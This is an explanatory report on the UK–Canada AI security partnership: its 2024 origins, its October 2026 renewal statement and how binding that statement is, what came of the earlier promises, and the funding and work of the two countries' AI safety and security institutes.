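# The UK–Canada AI Security Partnership and Its Renewal in October 2026

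## What the two governments announced on 13 October 2026

Under the UK–Canada AI security partnership, the British and Canadian governments work together on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They first announced it in May 2024, as the UK-Canada Science of AI Safety Partnership, and renewed it on 13 October 2026 with a joint statement of about 450 words. They want two public bodies that study and test AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, to keep cooperating. They also promise joint work on standards, information-sharing and technical matters.

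Evan Solomon, Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, was visiting London that day. The Cabinet Office published the British version, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), in the afternoon as a news story under its own name and that of Kanishka Narayan MP. Solomon's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, published the same text as a "Statement", *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Its only substantive addition is an opening sentence that links the renewal to his visit. By 15 October the department had announced from Dublin that the tour was over, in *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2026). Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London, had also advertised a talk by Solomon, *Sovereignty is not solitude* (2026),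 on how trust, opportunity and sovereign control shape Canada's approach to AI.

Most of the promises concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI security here means protection against serious harm from people misusing AI, attackers tampering with AI systems, or humans losing control of them. Some technical standards use the phrase more narrowly, to mean only keeping attackers out of AI systems. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In April 2026, for instance, the UK institute evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the test showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership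 of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

### The commitments

The two governments present the renewal as the next step after a series of announcements around the UN General Assembly in September. Canada is to contribute its strength in AI research, and Britain its experience in testing and evaluation. After this preamble, the promises take up three short paragraphs, about 120 words in total.

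Interoperable standards are matched closely enough that meeting one country's standards counts, wholly or partly, as meeting the other's. Resilience is a country's ability to withstand, respond to and recover from AI-related incidents. Coordinated evaluations are tests that two or more institutes plan together so that they can compare or combine the results.

The governments set no success criteria for anything they announced, so the fourth column below gives the minimum that would satisfy an ordinary reading of the wording.

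| Area | Commitment | Verb | Least that would count as fulfilment | Date, sum or responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Interoperable standards for AI security | "collaborating on" their development | Officials from both countries work on the same draft | None |
| Standards | Priority areas for later work on common international standards | "identifying" | An agreed list of topics | None |
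| Information-sharing | Arrangements for sharing information, including sensitive reporting | "enhance" | One new or faster channel | No date or sum; "appropriate Five Eyes channels", but no agency |
| Resilience | Lessons on building resilience at home | "share" | A paper or briefing passes from one government to the other | None |
| Technical cooperation | Regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methods and best practice | "establishing" | A recurring meeting at a known interval | None |
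| Technical cooperation | Staff exchanges | "exploring" | A discussion, whatever comes of it | None |
| Technical cooperation | Coordinated evaluations | "exploring" | A discussion, whatever comes of it | None |
| Whole partnership | Cooperation between the two institutes | "recommits to" | The institutes go on working together | The two institutes; no date or sum |

"Establishing regular exchanges" is the firmest promise in the table because a government could visibly fail to keep it. Anyone with the standing to ask could request the dates of the meetings. The promise isn't demanding, though, since a video call every quarter would probably satisfy it.

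The governments committed only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The two institutes could discuss exchanges for a year, decide that security clearances make them too much trouble, and still have done what their governments promised. This is a pity, because exchanges and evaluations are the most substantial items in the announcement. They would require people, money and access to models, and would produce something outsiders could examine. The wording on exchanges is also weaker than in 2024, when the governments said in the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* that they would put measures in place for professional exchanges and secondments. They have not explained why they are now only exploring them.

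News reports also tend to drop tentative verbs. *Canada, UK extend AI security partnership*, in the trade publication Telecompaper, reported that the renewal would include staff exchanges and joint evaluations. It left out the word "exploring", so someone who read only that article would think the governments had settled both.

The other verbs fall in between. "Enhance" means an improvement, but the public doesn't know the starting point, so nobody outside government can tell whether it has happened. "Collaborating on" standards commits the governments to working on standards but not to producing any. "Identifying priority areas for future cooperation" means only that they plan to choose what they will work on. The recommitment to cooperation between the institutes repeats a promise the two governments made ten months earlier in the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen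 ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025).

The last column of the table is nearly empty. The statement contains no budget, deadline or review date, and no procedure for handling disagreements or ending the arrangement. It does not require either government to report on progress to its own parliament or to the other government. The two institutes are named only in the summary at the top, and none of the three paragraphs of promises gives either of them a task.

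### Whether any of it is binding

A treaty creates obligations in international law, whereas a government that drops a political commitment may annoy an ally but breaks no law. *Treaties and MOUs* (2022), guidance from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), explains how Britain distinguishes the two. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is the usual British name for a written arrangement without legal force. A member of the House of Lords read out the guidance's central passage two months after publication, as recorded in Hansard's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022). According to that passage, the key difference is "whether or not there is an intention to create legally binding obligations", and "There is no hybrid".

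Whether the statement is legally binding depends on what the two governments intended, and the best evidence of that is their wording. In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (2024), Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer and consultant to the FCDO, sets out the vocabulary used in each kind of text. A treaty has parties, who "shall" do things and have obligations, while a non-binding text has participants, who "will" do things and have commitments. The October statement uses "will" throughout ("we will take action", "we will enhance", "we will share", "we will expand"). To a British treaty lawyer, "will" is the standard mark of a text without legal force, though it sounds like a firm promise to most readers.

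The governments describe the renewal as deepening a "partnership agreement first signed in 2024". This wording suggests a binding text, because Hill and the FCDO both tell drafters to avoid the word "agreement" in a non-binding one. But ministers use the word loosely. The peer who quoted the guidance in 2022 did so because a minister had called the MoU with Rwanda on asylum seekers an agreement. A text's label also doesn't decide whether it is binding. Jill Barrett, a former legal counsellor at the Foreign Office, told MPs that even an MoU could be a treaty if the parties meant it to be one, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The Scrutiny of International Treaties and other international agreements* (2022). International courts sometimes have to rule on whether a text is a treaty, and a paper for the Council of Europe examines six of their decisions.

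The rest of the evidence also shows that the renewal is a political commitment, not a treaty. The October text has no articles, no signature block and no clause on when it takes effect. It most closely resembles a joint communiqué, which the Australian foreign ministry's guidance, *Australia's practice concluding less than treaty status instruments*, lists among the ordinary non-treaty forms. It lacks only an explicit statement that it creates no legally binding obligations. The UK government's *Joint declaration of intent* (2026), issued in August for its AI partnership with Ukraine, ends with such a statement. The two governments may have thought that a press statement didn't need one.

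It is possible that the two governments also have a longer, signed document that they have not published. Neither links to one or describes a signing on 13 October, but this is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because the UK does not publish all its MoUs. The Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties*, a guide for barristers, says that the UK does not publish MoUs or register them with the United Nations, although some do appear on the UK government's website, such as the *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation in the field of conflict resolution* with Qatar. According to a speaker in the same Hansard debate, the government told a Lords committee in 2022 that it had never accepted any convention of routinely publishing non-binding arrangements. An unpublished MoU would almost certainly be non-binding as well, but it might contain the contact points, timetable and review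 date that the public text lacks.

The reference to a signature in 2024 is also puzzling, because in May of that year the governments announced only an "intent" and said they were still working toward an MoU. Either they signed something later, or the 2026 text uses the word "signed" carelessly.

### Why keep it informal?

A treaty would have required far more work. The FCDO's lawyers must have the chance to comment on every draft, and the department then publishes the treaty, lays it before Parliament and registers it with the United Nations, as the FCDO's *UK Treaties* explains. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a treaty that needs ratification must be laid before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can in principle keep blocking it indefinitely. None of these steps is required for a non-binding text. Ministers do not even have to tell Parliament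 that it exists, and MPs have no established way to debate it, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*.

Barrett gave MPs several reasons why a government might prefer an informal agreement that fit this case well. One is flexibility, because officials can update a non-binding text whenever the technical detail changes, while a treaty on how to evaluate frontier models could be out of date before the 21 days were up. Another is confidentiality, because treaties are published and some of what the two countries want to share is sensitive enough for Five Eyes channels. A framework for cooperation may also not need legal force, since neither side is trying to bind the other and a dispute over something like a cancelled secondment is unlikely to reach an international tribunal.

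Barrett also listed a worse reason, which is that a government may want to avoid scrutiny. She thought urgency could justify skipping parliamentary procedure, but that it was wrong to skip it to escape questions. There is no sign of that motive here, but the rules would not stop a government that had it, which is what bothers the system's critics in Parliament.

Lord Goldsmith made their case in March 2026, as he stepped down as chair of the Lords committee that examines treaties. In Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), he complained that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, and that the government often chooses the form. Lord German, a Liberal Democrat, said the government's assurance that it would give Parliament timely information about significant non-binding texts did not amount to scrutiny.

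Baroness Chapman, the Foreign Office minister who answered them, defended non-binding texts as "an incredibly useful diplomatic tool" and said they contained nothing very contentious and no new policy. According to Hansard, she also said she did not know how many she had signed in almost two years as a minister. In May 2026 another Foreign Office minister, Seema Malhotra, confirmed in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Treaties* (2026), that the FCDO keeps no central list of these texts. Without one, it is harder for the government to check whether it has kept the commitments in them.

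How much weight should the objection carry in this case? The example that critics return to is the asylum arrangement with Rwanda. There a UK Parliament committee found it unacceptable that the safeguards for the people being relocated were unenforceable, because they stood in a political agreement and not in a treaty. That was a case about individual rights. The renewal with Canada takes no rights from anyone, and legal force would add little to it, since most of its promises are too loose for anyone to break. (Lawyers are still arguing about whether such texts can have legal effects of some kind; a United Nations paper on the subject sets out to clarify the point.)

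The thin content is harder to excuse, because an informal arrangement can still set dates and duties. Under one of the non-binding texts that Hill collected as examples, the participants meet within sixty days to agree an action plan with timetables. Another runs until either side gives six months' written notice. Britain and Ukraine named senior defence officials to drive their AI partnership and promised further arrangements within a few months.

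Both countries have gone further with Australia on this subject by agreeing memoranda of understanding (MoUs). The UK institute signed one with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, as the trade body ADS reported in *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). Canada has one too, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*. An MoU is no more enforceable than a press statement, but it at least gives officials on both sides a document to consult when they disagree about what they promised.

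For now, MPs and peers are best placed to press the matter in Britain, since they can put written questions to ministers. They could start by asking whether the regular exchanges have begun and how often they take place.

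## The 2024 partnership and what came of it

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's Technology Secretary, and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, announced the partnership on 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. Canada had no AI safety institute at the time. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, had reported in early April that Champagne was still considering one, and the government did not launch it until November. Donelan had told the same outlet in January that Britain would give Canada information about its testing, including the results. So Britain had most of the expertise to offer at first. The ministers left many details of the partnership for later.

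The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), published on the day of the announcement, highlighted a secondment scheme, shared priority access to a new British computing resource, and joint research on "systemic AI safety". There is little public evidence that the two countries carried out any of these plans together. The best-documented result of their cooperation is a research fund that the ministers did not mention in 2024.

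### What became of each promise

Neither government appears to have announced any secondments (temporary postings to another organisation) since the ministers promised measures to arrange them. In June 2026 an MP asked what progress Britain had made in working with Canada on AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the technology department, replied that the two institutes were collaborating and that the countries were cooperating on supercomputing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not mention secondments, though his answer was only a paragraph long. A few people may have moved between the institutes without publicity, but a minister asked about progress would have had good reason to mention a working exchange scheme.

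The UK institute had priority access to part of the AI Research Resource, Britain's publicly funded supercomputing capacity for AI research. Alongside a broader promise on computing, the ministers promised that the institute would share this allocation with the Canadian institute for joint research. There is no public record of the Canadian institute using it.

The broad promise was that the two countries would share computing resources, and they have acted on this one. Narayan told the MP that in December 2025 they had agreed a partnership between Britain's National Supercomputing Centre in Edinburgh and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which provides computing to researchers. It built on a 2024 memorandum about computing. Solomon called the partnership "a huge win for both countries" in the UK government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI*. But it serves research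 in general, and neither AI institute is a partner.

Systemic AI safety means protecting the parts of society that use AI, such as hospitals and financial markets, rather than making the AI models themselves safer. The two institutes intended to develop this field with their American counterpart. Britain did set up a grants programme, which it first announced at the Seoul summit. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 teams applied and 20 won seed grants of up to £200,000 each. Two British funding bodies ran the assessment and the UK institute made the final choice. The publication does not mention any role for the Canadian or American institutes.

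One of the 20 projects has Canadian leaders. Researchers from Oxford, McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, are studying how to make AI agents that can be trusted on whether information is true. The ministers described much more than a British programme with one partly Canadian project, so this promise has at best been partly kept.

The two countries did better on the commitment that involved other countries. The ministers had promised to develop an international network of institutes, and the UK government listed both countries among the signatories of the founding statement in Seoul. The network started work in San Francisco that November. The Canadian institute later hosted the network's third in-person meeting, in Vancouver, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing officials prepared for Solomon to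 use in Parliament. The ministers kept this promise, though the network has ten members and would very probably exist without a separate British-Canadian partnership.

The ministers had also promised to create "pathways" for sharing expertise on testing. They partly kept this promise, again through the network. The same briefing describes multilingual model tests led by Singapore and the UK, with Canadian contributions in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

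It is unclear what happened to the last two promises. The governments expected their institutes to work together on future editions of the international scientific report on AI risk, and said they would regularly exchange information about standards. Neither Narayan's answer nor the Canadian briefing covers these, but that is weak evidence of failure, because officials can exchange information on standards for years without producing anything the public would see.

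### The Growth and Innovation Partnership of 2025

In the October 2026 statement, the governments said the renewal also built on a Growth and Innovation Partnership. Keir Starmer and Mark Carney, then the two prime ministers, announced that partnership in Ottawa on 15 June 2025. It covers subjects ranging from trade to nuclear fusion, and the UK government's *Joint statement* (2025) devotes one paragraph to AI.

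In that paragraph the prime ministers promised to deepen their work on frontier AI "to support our national security". The 2024 ministers had talked about safe development and foundational research but had not mentioned national security. The prime ministers also promised "a partnership agreement" to strengthen existing collaboration between the two institutes. The rest of the paragraph concerns Cohere, a Canadian AI company that was to have a separate MoU with each government. Under the Canadian MoU, Cohere would work with the Canadian institute and develop plans for data centres in Canada, and under the British one it would expand in the UK.

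AI comes up twice more in the prime ministers' statement. A new working group on trade would explore cooperation on sovereign AI infrastructure, meaning computing facilities under a country's own control, and report within six months. Under the heading on defence and security, the two countries would explore research partnerships to fill gaps in AI security and to adapt AI models for national security work.

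The part involving Cohere went ahead. Canada signed its memorandum with the company on 19 August 2025, and BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that both governments had signed one. The British memorandum included exploring possible uses of AI in defence.

The partnership agreement between the institutes is harder to trace, because neither government seems to have published a document under that name. The closest candidate is the funding arrangement the two institutes made six weeks later for the Alignment Project. Canadian officials described it in their 2025 briefing as a "collaborative partnership signed with the UK AI Security Institute", which is close to the prime ministers' wording. This suggests but does not confirm that it was the promised agreement. The prime ministers may have meant something broader, in which case the October 2026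 renewal would be a late attempt at it.

### The Alignment Project

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and keep them under human control. The UK institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund this research around the world. The Government of Canada (2025) announced on 30 July that the Canadian institute would contribute C$1 million through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs part of the institute's research programme. The fund then totalled C$29 million (£15.9 million). Its other backers included Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

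The project offers researchers grants, computing power and advice from the UK institute's alignment team, and private funders may invest in commercial ideas. By the time of the first awards, new backers had raised total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At the exchange rate in the original announcement, Canada's contribution is about 2 per cent of the total.

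More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. The UK institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. Sixty succeeded, including one from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system that checks its own hypotheses and makes its reasoning easier for people to inspect.

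The Canadian money is easiest to follow through Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Four projects at Canadian universities received C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year:

| Lead researcher | University | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zhijing Jin | Toronto | Can game theory give provable guarantees about how groups of AI agents behave? |
| Linglong Kong | Alberta | Can further training reliably correct a model that has started to misbehave after release? |
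| Yonatan Kahn | Toronto | Can simulated physics data, where researchers know the right answer, show how AI models learn? |
| Bei Jiang | Alberta | How can testers estimate failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch? |

Jiang's project is the most relevant to the institutes' own work. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in ten million conversations. A tester who runs ten thousand conversations will almost certainly see none, so they can't tell this model from one that is ten times safer. Statisticians in other fields have tools for estimating such rare events, and Jiang plans to apply them to language models.

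The four grants total C$660,000 for the first year. At the same rate, the remaining C$340,000 of the pledge would cover a second year for only two of them. Canada's contribution appears to have gone to researchers in Canada. This is normal for an international fund, but readers may take "contributing to a UK project" to mean that Ottawa sent the money to London.

The 2024 partnership may have helped bring Canada into the coalition by putting the two institutes in regular contact, though it was probably not necessary. The ministers had said the two countries would jointly identify further research priorities, and alignment fits that description. But companies and charities joined the coalition without any agreement between governments, and Canada did not mention the partnership when it announced its contribution.

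The project's future is also uncertain. When the UK institute announced the 60 awards, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. According to its *The Alignment Project*, the institute had closed applications by August 2026 and thought a similar programme "unlikely" that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

### Was the memorandum ever signed?

In 2026 the two governments said they had signed an agreement in 2024. The ministers were still working towards an MoU on AI safety in May 2024, so if they did sign an agreement that year, it was between late May and December. No such document seems to be public, and most of the later evidence suggests that it does not exist.

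In June 2025 the prime ministers were still promising an agreement between the institutes, and they did not refer to an earlier one. In a briefing on the Canadian institute later that year, Canadian officials mentioned its memoranda with Cohere and Canada's National Research Council, and the alignment funding, but no memorandum with Britain on AI safety. When Narayan answered a question specifically about Canada in June 2026, he also cited no memorandum on safety, only the 2024 one on computing.

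Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government in the House of Lords in March 2026, gave a more ambiguous answer. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records her saying that the UK institute had agreements with the American and Singaporean bodies "and other international partners". Those partners could include Canada.

Donelan and Champagne signed two memoranda on 31 January 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Dual memorandums of understanding cement Canada–UK science and innovation ties* (2024). One covered science, technology and innovation, and the other was the computing memorandum that Narayan mentioned. Both predate the May announcement. In December 2025 Solomon and a British minister, Ian Murray, signed another in Montréal. The Government of Canada said it followed from the prime ministers' commitments of June, which included AI safety, but it covers digital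 government and the digital economy.

The UK and Canadian governments have both been open about their memoranda with Australia, whose Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the Canadian one as *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reported in July that the Canadian and South Korean institutes had signed one too. It would be odd if the UK and Canada had signed a similar memorandum with each other and kept quiet about it.

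The October 2026 statement, which the Cabinet Office published, describes the 2024 partnership as "first announced in May 2024" and, a few paragraphs later, as "first signed in 2024". The word "signed" is most likely careless drafting, because the statement also says the Growth and Innovation Partnership was "signed in 2025", although the prime ministers used the word "announced" at the time. Someone may also have confused the May partnership with the memoranda of January 2024. There may be an unpublished memorandum, but on the public evidence the governments have not kept their promise to work towards one.

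### How the 2026 text differs

The second text is in some ways more ambitious than the first, and in others it is a retreat.

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Create pathways for sharing expertise | Hold regular exchanges; explore coordinated evaluations | Broader |
| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Explore staff exchanges | Weaker |
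| Computing | Share resources, including the UK institute's priority access | Nothing | Dropped |
| Research | Find joint priorities; study systemic AI safety with the US institute | No joint research programme | Dropped |
| Resilience | Nothing under that name | Share lessons on domestic resilience | New |
| Sensitive information | Nothing | Use Five Eyes channels where appropriate | New |
| Standards | Exchange information on each country's work | Collaborate on developing interoperable standards | Stronger |
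| International work | Develop a network of institutes; jointly advance scientific reports | Recent diplomacy mentioned, with no specific joint task | Weaker |
| Memorandum | Work towards one | Nothing | Dropped |

The vocabulary also changed, from "AI safety" throughout the ministers' 2024 text to mostly "AI security" in the governments' 2026 text, as one would expect after the UK institute changed its name in 2025. The new text does not mention the Alignment Project, the clearest result of the two institutes' cooperation.

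The governments have not explained these changes, so their reasons can only be inferred. For shared computing, one possible reason is that Canada now has more of its own. In December 2024 it launched a C$2 billion computing strategy that includes C$705 million for a Canadian-owned supercomputing system, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026). That spending reduces Canada's need for a share in another country's allocation. The Edinburgh agreement may be a simpler explanation, because it gave the two countries a separate arrangement for cooperating on computing, so the AI institutes no longer had to deal with it.

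The new text does not mention the US institute, probably because the ministers dropped the systemic safety programme, the only context in which they had mentioned it in 2024. There is also some support for reading the omission as a sign of political distance from Washington. In April 2026 Kendall, the British Technology Secretary, told reporters that Britain would work with other "middle powers", including Canada, to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate, Reuters reported. But Baroness Lloyd had confirmed a month earlier that the UK institute still had an agreement with its American counterpart. The United States also belongs to Five Eyes, so the new text gives it a role in handling the most sensitive information.

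Systemic safety may partly continue under the name "resilience". When the UK institute announced its 20 grants, it said the programme aimed to increase "societal resilience to AI-related risks", and the summary of the October statement also refers to "societal resilience". If this is the same idea, the commitment has shrunk, since sharing lessons is much less work than running a research programme together.

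The Five Eyes clause probably describes a channel that was already in use, and the governments may only have acknowledged it publicly by writing it into the partnership. Baroness Lloyd said in March 2026 that the UK institute worked "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners on AI capabilities that affect national security. The prime ministers had also classed frontier AI as a national security matter in 2025.

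Coordinated evaluations have a more practical explanation. Canada had no institute to coordinate with in May 2024 but had one by October 2026. That institute had experience of the network's joint tests, and in June 2026 Canada had promised it another C$50 million, partly for evaluating models. British officials may also have been working from a template. In the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, the British and Australian institutes promised to share information on frontier AI capabilities and collaborate on best practices in evaluation, which is very close to the summary of the Canadian text.

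The weaker wording on staff exchanges is the hardest change to interpret favourably. If a scheme had been running since 2024, the governments would have had no reason to start "exploring" one in 2026. Most likely, the measures the ministers promised never took effect and officials did not want to repeat the promise. The two governments do know how to run exchanges in a more sensitive field. In their joint statement of June 2025, the prime ministers said they would expand the exchange of officers between their security and intelligence organisations.

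## The UK and Canadian institutes that do the work

The British and Canadian governments rely on two institutes to carry out their partnership. The UK institute employs its own scientists to test AI models. The Canadian institute is an office inside a ministry, and so far it has mostly paid or directed outside researchers. In June 2026 the Canadian government announced money for the institute to do more of its own testing.

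### The UK AI Security Institute

In November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. His department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

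The timing made people suspicious because Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI, and critics already thought the government was losing interest in safety. Kyle called the change a logical next step that would help the economy grow.

The institute's later work suggests that the new name changed less than critics feared. Five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project to study human control of AI, a central worry of the people who had talked about "safety". The shift away from social harms was clearer, as the department's examples did not include bias or discrimination. The Canadian institute still funds research on both.

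The UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the department. The institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and responsibility for the public sector's use of AI, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*. This is why the Cabinet Office published the October statement with Canada. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce close to his office to lead the government's overall AI strategy.

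Being nearer the prime minister should help the institute's staff when they have a worrying test result to report. But the Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned that moving responsibilities again would create uncertainty and a loss of focus, just when the old department had recovered from its own creation. That warning was about the department as a whole. The AI institute continued testing, and by 12 October it was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

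The institute does not appear to have its own statute, so a prime minister can move it by announcement, and a later one could probably shrink or close it almost as easily.

On 24 October, HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, announced an additional £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money will pay for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers or what existing funding it adds to. It would come to £60 million a year over two years but only £30 million a year over four, so the total is a poor guide to how fast the institute can grow.

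The Chancellor, John Healey, included the £120 million in his Budget on 28 October, as part of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. Some of the rest goes to bodies whose work may overlap with the institute's:

- £165 million for a biosecurity programme, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
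- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for AI-based cyber defences
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls

The institute already studies loss of control, and it is not yet clear how it will divide this work with the new unit. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and OpenAI already helps pay for the Alignment Project. The British government therefore increasingly depends on support from firms whose products it is supposed to examine, though this does not prove that the companies influence the institute's tests.

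The Treasury did not publish a headcount with the new money. The institute works closely with the security services and Downing Street, and two of its senior appointments reflect this. Early in 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to *AI Security Institute* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser.

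The institute has had priority access to part of the computing power in Britain's AI Research Resource. An evaluator needs less computing power than a developer because it doesn't have to train a frontier model from scratch, and it can often test a company's model on the company's own machines. Its own computers matter more when its scientists study a model's internal workings or retrain it.

The institute's own research focuses on dangerous capabilities and how well safeguards work. It also funds outside academics through the Alignment Project and the systemic safety grants.

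The UK institute's most distinctive feature is its access to unreleased models. It tests the most powerful ones before companies release them, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026. Developers give it this access by agreement. When Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic around the start of April 2026, GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reported that it mirrored the company's arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. Under the Australian memorandum, Anthropic shares what it learns about emerging capabilities and risks, and takes part in joint evaluations. The British terms are presumably similar.

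The US government may also have some say over this access. The Cabinet Office said the evaluations in October followed work with leading developers and the US government. If American officials help to arrange the access, Britain's position depends partly on staying on good terms with them.

The institute publishes some of its findings. In a December 2025 report, it concluded that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work. Britain also planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at a July 2026 meeting of the international network of institutes, according to Reuters.

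### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Champagne launched the Canadian institute on 12 November 2024, a year after Britain set up its own. It is part of his former department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, where a dedicated office oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

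When Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name, the Canadian institute kept the word in its English name. Its French name uses *sécurité*, which means both safety and security. In the English version of the launch announcement, Champagne calls it the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", probably because someone translated his words from French.

Like its British counterpart, the Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of a government department and does not appear to have its own statute. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reports that the institute has no regulatory authority because its role is to fund research and inform policy.

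The government gave the institute C$50 million over five years, about 2 per cent of the C$2.4 billion it set aside for AI in the 2024 budget. More than half of the C$50 million went to CIFAR under a C$27 million research agreement that runs from November 2024 to March 2029, according to the federal spending register, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. That left C$23 million, or less than C$5 million a year, for the institute's office, the government's own research projects and everything else.

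Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All, Canada's national AI strategy, on 4 June 2026. In it, the government promised the institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The government gave no timetable for spending the money. CFJC Today, a Canadian news site, described the whole strategy as light on timelines and details.

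The emphasis on evaluations is the biggest change. The institute's mandate already included testing models when it launched in 2024, but a senior official told The Logic that Ottawa had not decided which risks to test for, or whether to test models before release. The strategy makes evaluations a main activity and calls for the institute to carry them out in a way the public can follow. It does not specify whether the institute will test models before release.

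The Canadian government's reasons for wanting this differ from Britain's. AI for All is largely a plan to get Canadians using AI. The government wants the share of businesses using it to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and thinks distrust is holding them back. It cites an international study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. It therefore expects safety work to make people more willing to adopt the technology. This puts the institute in an awkward position if it finds that a popular product is unsafe, because publishing the result would be honest but would reduce the trust the institute is supposed to build.

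The institute's published descriptions give no headcount. Many of its researchers are employed by universities or other institutes. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR counted more than 55 experts in its part of the programme in 2025. These experts are part of a research community, so the figure is not comparable to the headcount of a testing team on a government payroll.

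The government also did not mention any dedicated computing power for the institute when it launched it. It now plans to build a world-leading supercomputer by 2031 but has not said that the institute will get a share. Some of the researchers the institute relies on have found another source of computing power. In July 2026 Anthropic committed C$10 million, largely as credits for its Claude models, to Canadian institutions, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. The recipients include Canada's three national AI institutes, which are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

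In Canada, CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose, while the National Research Council, the government's research organisation, runs projects that ministers or officials request. The government also assigned the council subjects such as cybersecurity and any projects involving foreign institutes. A British proposal for joint research would therefore probably go to the council, even though much of the academic talent Canada advertises works through CIFAR.

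CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. The first ten received C$100,000 each, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. That leaves about C$1.4 million for the two larger projects, which study AI-generated evidence in the courts and AI models that handle some dialects worse than others. Yoshua Bengio leads one of the first ten, which looks for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Researchers at Mila are studying the dangers of companion chatbots to vulnerable users.

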